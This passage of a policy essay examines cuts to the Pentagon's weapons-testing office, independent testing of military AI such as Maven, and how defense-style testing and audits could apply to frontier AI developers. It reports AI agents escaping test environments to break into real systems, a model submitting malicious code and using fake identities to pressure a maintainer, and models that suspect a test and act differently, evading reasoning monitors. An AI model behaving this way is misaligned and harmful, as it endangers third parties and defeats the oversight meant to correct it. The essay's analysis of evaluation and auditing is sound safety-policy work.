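The staff cut does not fully explain why the list is shorter. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had been canceled or merged, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. DOT&E has 45 posts for 173 programs, or about four programs per post. In 1997 it had more than five per post, and GAO still credited it with making tests more realistic. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff.

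The office's loss of expertise may matter more than the ratio. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both, with particular gaps in electronic warfare. For about two months, they lost access to test data that a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, held for them. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals and could deal with the services on more equal terms. Hegseth's reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, even though the AI manual still needs procedures for generative AI.

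GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a case where this had happened. DOT&E still criticized weapons in fiscal 2025, which ended four months after the order. By its own figures, it judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective that year, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse.

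The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff can't easily make up the difference. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon then counted 378 uses of AI across the department. GAO's October report recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and define roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible-AI problems. Even fully staffed, the responsible-AI office would not be independent in the way DOT&E is. AI office officials told GAO that its job was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers.

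### Maven, GenAI.mil and Agent Network

DOT&E has confirmed that some systems reach troops before an operational test. Of 26 evaluations in its fiscal 2025 report, it rated the testing fully adequate in 16, a similar share to earlier years. One reason it gave for the other ten was a "lack of operational testing prior to early fielding", though it did not name the systems in that passage. So early fielding is a known problem in weapons generally, but this does not establish that AI systems have skipped independent tests.

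Maven is the most important case because it affects decisions about whom to strike. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find and identify objects in images and video. Central Command accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Testers can check an object detector against correct answers withheld from the developer, but a ranked list of targets has to be judged against the intelligence, the commander's aims and the law.

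DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no article on Maven. Someone may still have tested it, since DOT&E can oversee a program without giving it an article, a service agency may have run its own trials, and the results could be classified. The public record doesn't show whether an independent tester ever evaluated Claude and Maven together, with the analysts who would use them, before the Iran campaign. The Pentagon should be able to give at least a yes or no answer about a system used at that scale.

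GenAI.mil raises a different difficulty because it has no single mission for testers to judge it against. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to offer generative models to its 3 million personnel. That was too late for DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report. One person may use the platform to tidy up a memo and another to help plan an operation, and reliability can differ greatly between those tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the spread is a good reason to test particular uses and not the platform as a whole.

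Agent Network is a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with users by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline for its priority AI projects and had not said what their status was. On that evidence, it is too early to accuse Agent Network of bypassing an operational test. DOT&E would do well to add the program to its list now, while testers can still influence the design.

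Outsiders also have less access to test findings than they did. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view on its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American vulnerabilities from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some basis, since AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts. But the reports had been public for years. On August 17, POGO found them still available by direct link, and it has posted copies. Removing the links therefore does little to protect the old reports. Withholding future reports as well would matter more, because findings on the new AI systems would appear in them.

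### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth justified the cuts to DOT&E by citing an internal review that had found redundant functions and functions not required by law, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He estimated savings of $300 million a year. There is some duplication, since the services' own agencies run and evaluate the tests, but part of it is deliberate because a second evaluation is meant to catch what the service missed or played down. It is also unclear whether the services can take on more work. DOT&E's annual report includes plans to study the effect of "recent T&E workforce reductions" across the department.

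The argument from speed is stronger. Hegseth said in November 2025, according to Military Times, that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in using them. Troops who wait for a better tool must fight with the old one, and a year's delay can lead to deaths just as a faulty weapon can. Hegseth described barriers in testing as "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Many in Congress share his impatience. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon acquires innovative technologies.

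The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a model summarizes a supply document badly, the user can correct it and report the fault, and early release may be the quickest way to improve the tool. But feedback after a mistaken strike comes too late for the people it hit. The January strategy applies the same preference for speed to both kinds of use.

DOT&E's leadership also accepts part of the case. In the annual report, Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of director, called for reducing or even eliminating the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. He wanted operational testers to join programs early and use data from every stage. As with the earlier proposals to merge the phases, much depends on who decides which data to trust.

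The Pentagon is also looking for faster ways to test. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for an evaluation system that could assess new models as vendors release them. According to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, the system had to work with any vendor's model and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. It also had to simulate degraded networks and run automated attacks on the model. These requirements cover much of what the AI manual lacks for generative models, and such a system could make a 30-day schedule more realistic. But it was a request for proposals, and the independence of the results would depend on who chose the tasks and ran the tests.

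### What Congress has done

Congress's defense act of December 2025 created the pathway that exempts new software programs from the initial operational test, but Section 904 of the act also requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. In a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, restore the public reports and explain how he arrived at the $300 million. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. DOT&E had not submitted it by May.

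By August, DOT&E had a new director, Amy Henninger. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg story, names her as the official who ordered the reports taken down. The office was also analyzing its workload and staffing, which could support a request for more positions.

GAO made no formal recommendations in June, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. The fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill is an obvious place for that requirement, though *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon before the bill. A requirement limited to those programs would still not cover a commercial model that the Pentagon buys as an ordinary software service. To cover such models, Congress would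 have to require independent testing based on what the military uses a system for, such as choosing targets, regardless of the type of contract.

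## How far can the model be applied to frontier AI developers?

The 1983 law has force because the Pentagon can't buy a major weapon in quantity until the operational test is over. A company releasing a frontier model to the public faces no such checkpoint. It picks the release date and decides which outsiders may test the model before then.

Developers' own pre-release tests roughly correspond to developmental testing. Three outside bodies also test models or investigate failures. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The third, METR, is an independent nonprofit that evaluates models and investigates incidents by agreement with developers.

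| Element | Weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The contractor and the government, then a service test agency under DOT&E's oversight | The developer, then any outsiders it admits |
| Who pays | The program under test | The developer for its own tests, taxpayers for the UK institute and CAISI |
| Who controls access | Congress, which gave DOT&E a right to the records it needs | The developer, through voluntary agreements |
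| What is realistic | Production weapons, ordinary troops and field conditions | Often the task, but seldom the safeguards or the users |
| Who may publish | DOT&E, which sends Congress the same text as the Secretary | The UK institute publishes some findings, but the terms of most agreements are private |
| What a bad result can stop | Nothing automatically, though full production can't begin without the test | Nothing, unless the developer decides to wait |

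The government institutes' funding is better protected, because a developer in trouble can't cut their budgets the way a troubled weapon program can cut funding for its own test. Private evaluators are more exposed to this pressure if the company they examine also pays them.

By the Pentagon's definitions, most outside testing of frontier models is closer to developmental testing by independent testers than to operational testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The UK institute also tests models with developers' cyber filters switched off. This helps evaluators find the limits of what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the finished product works for ordinary users.

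CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

The UK institute is more open. In September 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that the OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The institute had tested the model before its public release. Its publication record currently compares well even with that of DOT&E, whose annual reports the Pentagon has removed from its website.

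### Access by invitation

DOT&E has a legal right to a program's records, but METR needs a contract to see a developer's. Anthropic signed one covering four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

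Those are generous terms, though Anthropic granted them after something had gone wrong. A developer might be less willing to grant them shortly before a valuable release.

Permission for employees to talk matters because evaluators often depend on staff to explain what the records mean. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

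ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, but gave no further detail. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

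The two sides may partly be describing the same conduct, which OpenAI regards as a breach of policy and Korbak as ordinary cooperation with an evaluator. OpenAI's statement did not identify the information or the policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right. METR's report was already out, so the dismissals did not block it. The researchers fear that colleagues will now speak less freely, but nobody has documented a case of this.

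Even on OpenAI's account, the episode exposes a weakness in access by invitation. The developer employs the people an evaluator needs to question, and it decides afterward whether they shared too much. An agreement like Anthropic's, which permits confidential disclosures in advance, leaves less room for such disputes.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one-off arrangements with regular audits. It notes that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Under the proposal, auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against internal evidence. They would examine the whole company, because a company with a well-behaved public product may also have a riskier internal model.

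The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through its software interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
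| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full internals of every model; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
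| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but largely accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they review major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

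Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they expected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and that the two higher levels might become feasible in 2027.

The tests by the UK institute and CAISI seem closest to AAL-1. METR's agreement with Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews, but covers particular incidents rather than the whole company. DOT&E's legal right to records is most like the authority auditors would have at AAL-3.

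The proposal draws heavily on financial auditing and, for the top level, on arms control, so it resembles defense testing more than it derives from it. But it also recommends a nonprofit, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, to supervise the auditors much as DOT&E supervises the service test agencies. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models and could gain work from such a system. That is a reason to examine the costs carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for deeper access.

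### Testing in stages and on hidden data

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), an Apollo Research memo addressed to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, applies the defense model directly. Under its plan, a model first goes through developmental testing in a controlled environment. If it does well enough, operational testing begins with low-stakes work such as automating documents, where the model has few permissions and uses unclassified information. Testers then move gradually to settings where a mistake would matter more.

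An AI model goes back to the previous stage of testing after a worrying result. For example, if a monitoring system flags a suspicious output in the field, testers could save the situation that led to it and run thousands of simulations from that point in the controlled environment.

A commercial developer could copy this sequence by giving a new AI model to a few customers with limited permissions before a general release. The defense model would add an independent tester who decides when the AI model may advance. Pistillo and Stix don't propose this for public releases, where the developer would still make that decision.

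NIST's new platform resembles another part of the defense model, the use of an independent test dataset, though NIST's plan does not cite that model. NIST (2026) launched the platform, called the AI Technology Evaluation, in July as a neutral host for tests on such datasets. Organizations with suitable data contribute a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer AI models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes each model's name and scores on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty.

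The platform started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and caution against expecting similar performance on new tasks. These measurements are useful, but they are far from a test of whether a model is safe to release. NIST will also need to refresh the datasets, because repeated scoring makes them less secret, as it does with the Pentagon's datasets.

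### When a realistic test reaches real people

Weapons testers can clear people from a firing range before they start. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that it is hard to keep bystanders out of reach of an AI agent on the open internet. It was using 122 runs across seven models to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable attacker would have.

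In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake identities, and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. A human reviewer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The activity began on July 25. The institute noticed it on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, and the institute acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

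Realism revealed behavior that earlier tests had missed. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found in its own four incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it faced such a task. The fault explains only part of the behavior, because the agent also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions.

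The best response to the danger is to give a model more access only after it has behaved well with less, as Pistillo and Stix propose. An agent could start in a sealed network and then gain specific connections. UK AISI is now adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It later tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, using language models to imitate the outside world. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

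Using an outside tester doesn't guarantee containment either. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards. That is sensible, but it also gives the developer another way to influence who may test.

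### If the model suspects a test

A simulation keeps the public safe, but a model, unlike a missile, may notice that it is in one and behave differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the UK scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

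They therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's experiments support this. When researchers edited the record of one of the company's own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and it stopped only when the signs that the setting was real were unambiguous.

This reply doesn't work when a model behaves well, since a model that suspects it is being tested may be behaving well for that reason. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated.

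Testers therefore also need to watch what a model does in actual use and not rely on its explanations. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Its monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior.

### No single buyer or mission

DOT&E could judge the P-8A against its mission of hunting submarines. A general-purpose model has no equivalent mission that would give "effective" a single meaning, because one customer wants it to write software and another wants advice about an illness.

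An auditor can partly solve this problem by testing the developer's own claims. If a company says that its safeguards block help with cyberattacks, that claim can serve as the specification. Large customers can also define their own missions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their contracts, with stricter terms for fields such as health and defense. Such testing would produce verdicts on particular claims and uses, much like the narrow claims that Richard and colleagues thought testing could support for military agents. Still, no one would define a mission for ordinary consumers.

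### Models that change after release

Weapons also change after testing, but an AI developer can alter a model's standing instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself, and can do so far more often than weapons are modified.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, conduct a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing behavior. Extensive monitoring of this kind is part of AAL-3, which is not yet available. Evaluators could already state what would make their findings expire, with almost no extra effort.

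### No law that makes a release wait

No American law appears to require an independent test before a developer releases a frontier model. In August 2026 the White House finalized a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It asks companies to share new models with the government before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the text was still not public. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

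DOT&E can't veto a weapon, and the 1983 law guarantees only a test and a report. A law for frontier models could likewise require an independent test and a report before release and leave the decision to the developer, who would then have to defend it. This responds to the many critics who say the analogy fails because a developer can ignore a bad result or release the model before the result arrives.

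Timing would be the main difficulty. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers sometimes release a new version in less time than that. A rule that covered every version would either delay minor updates or push auditors toward superficial tests. Legislators could limit the full requirement to major new models and allow shorter tests for updates, but someone independent of the developer would have to decide which releases count as major.
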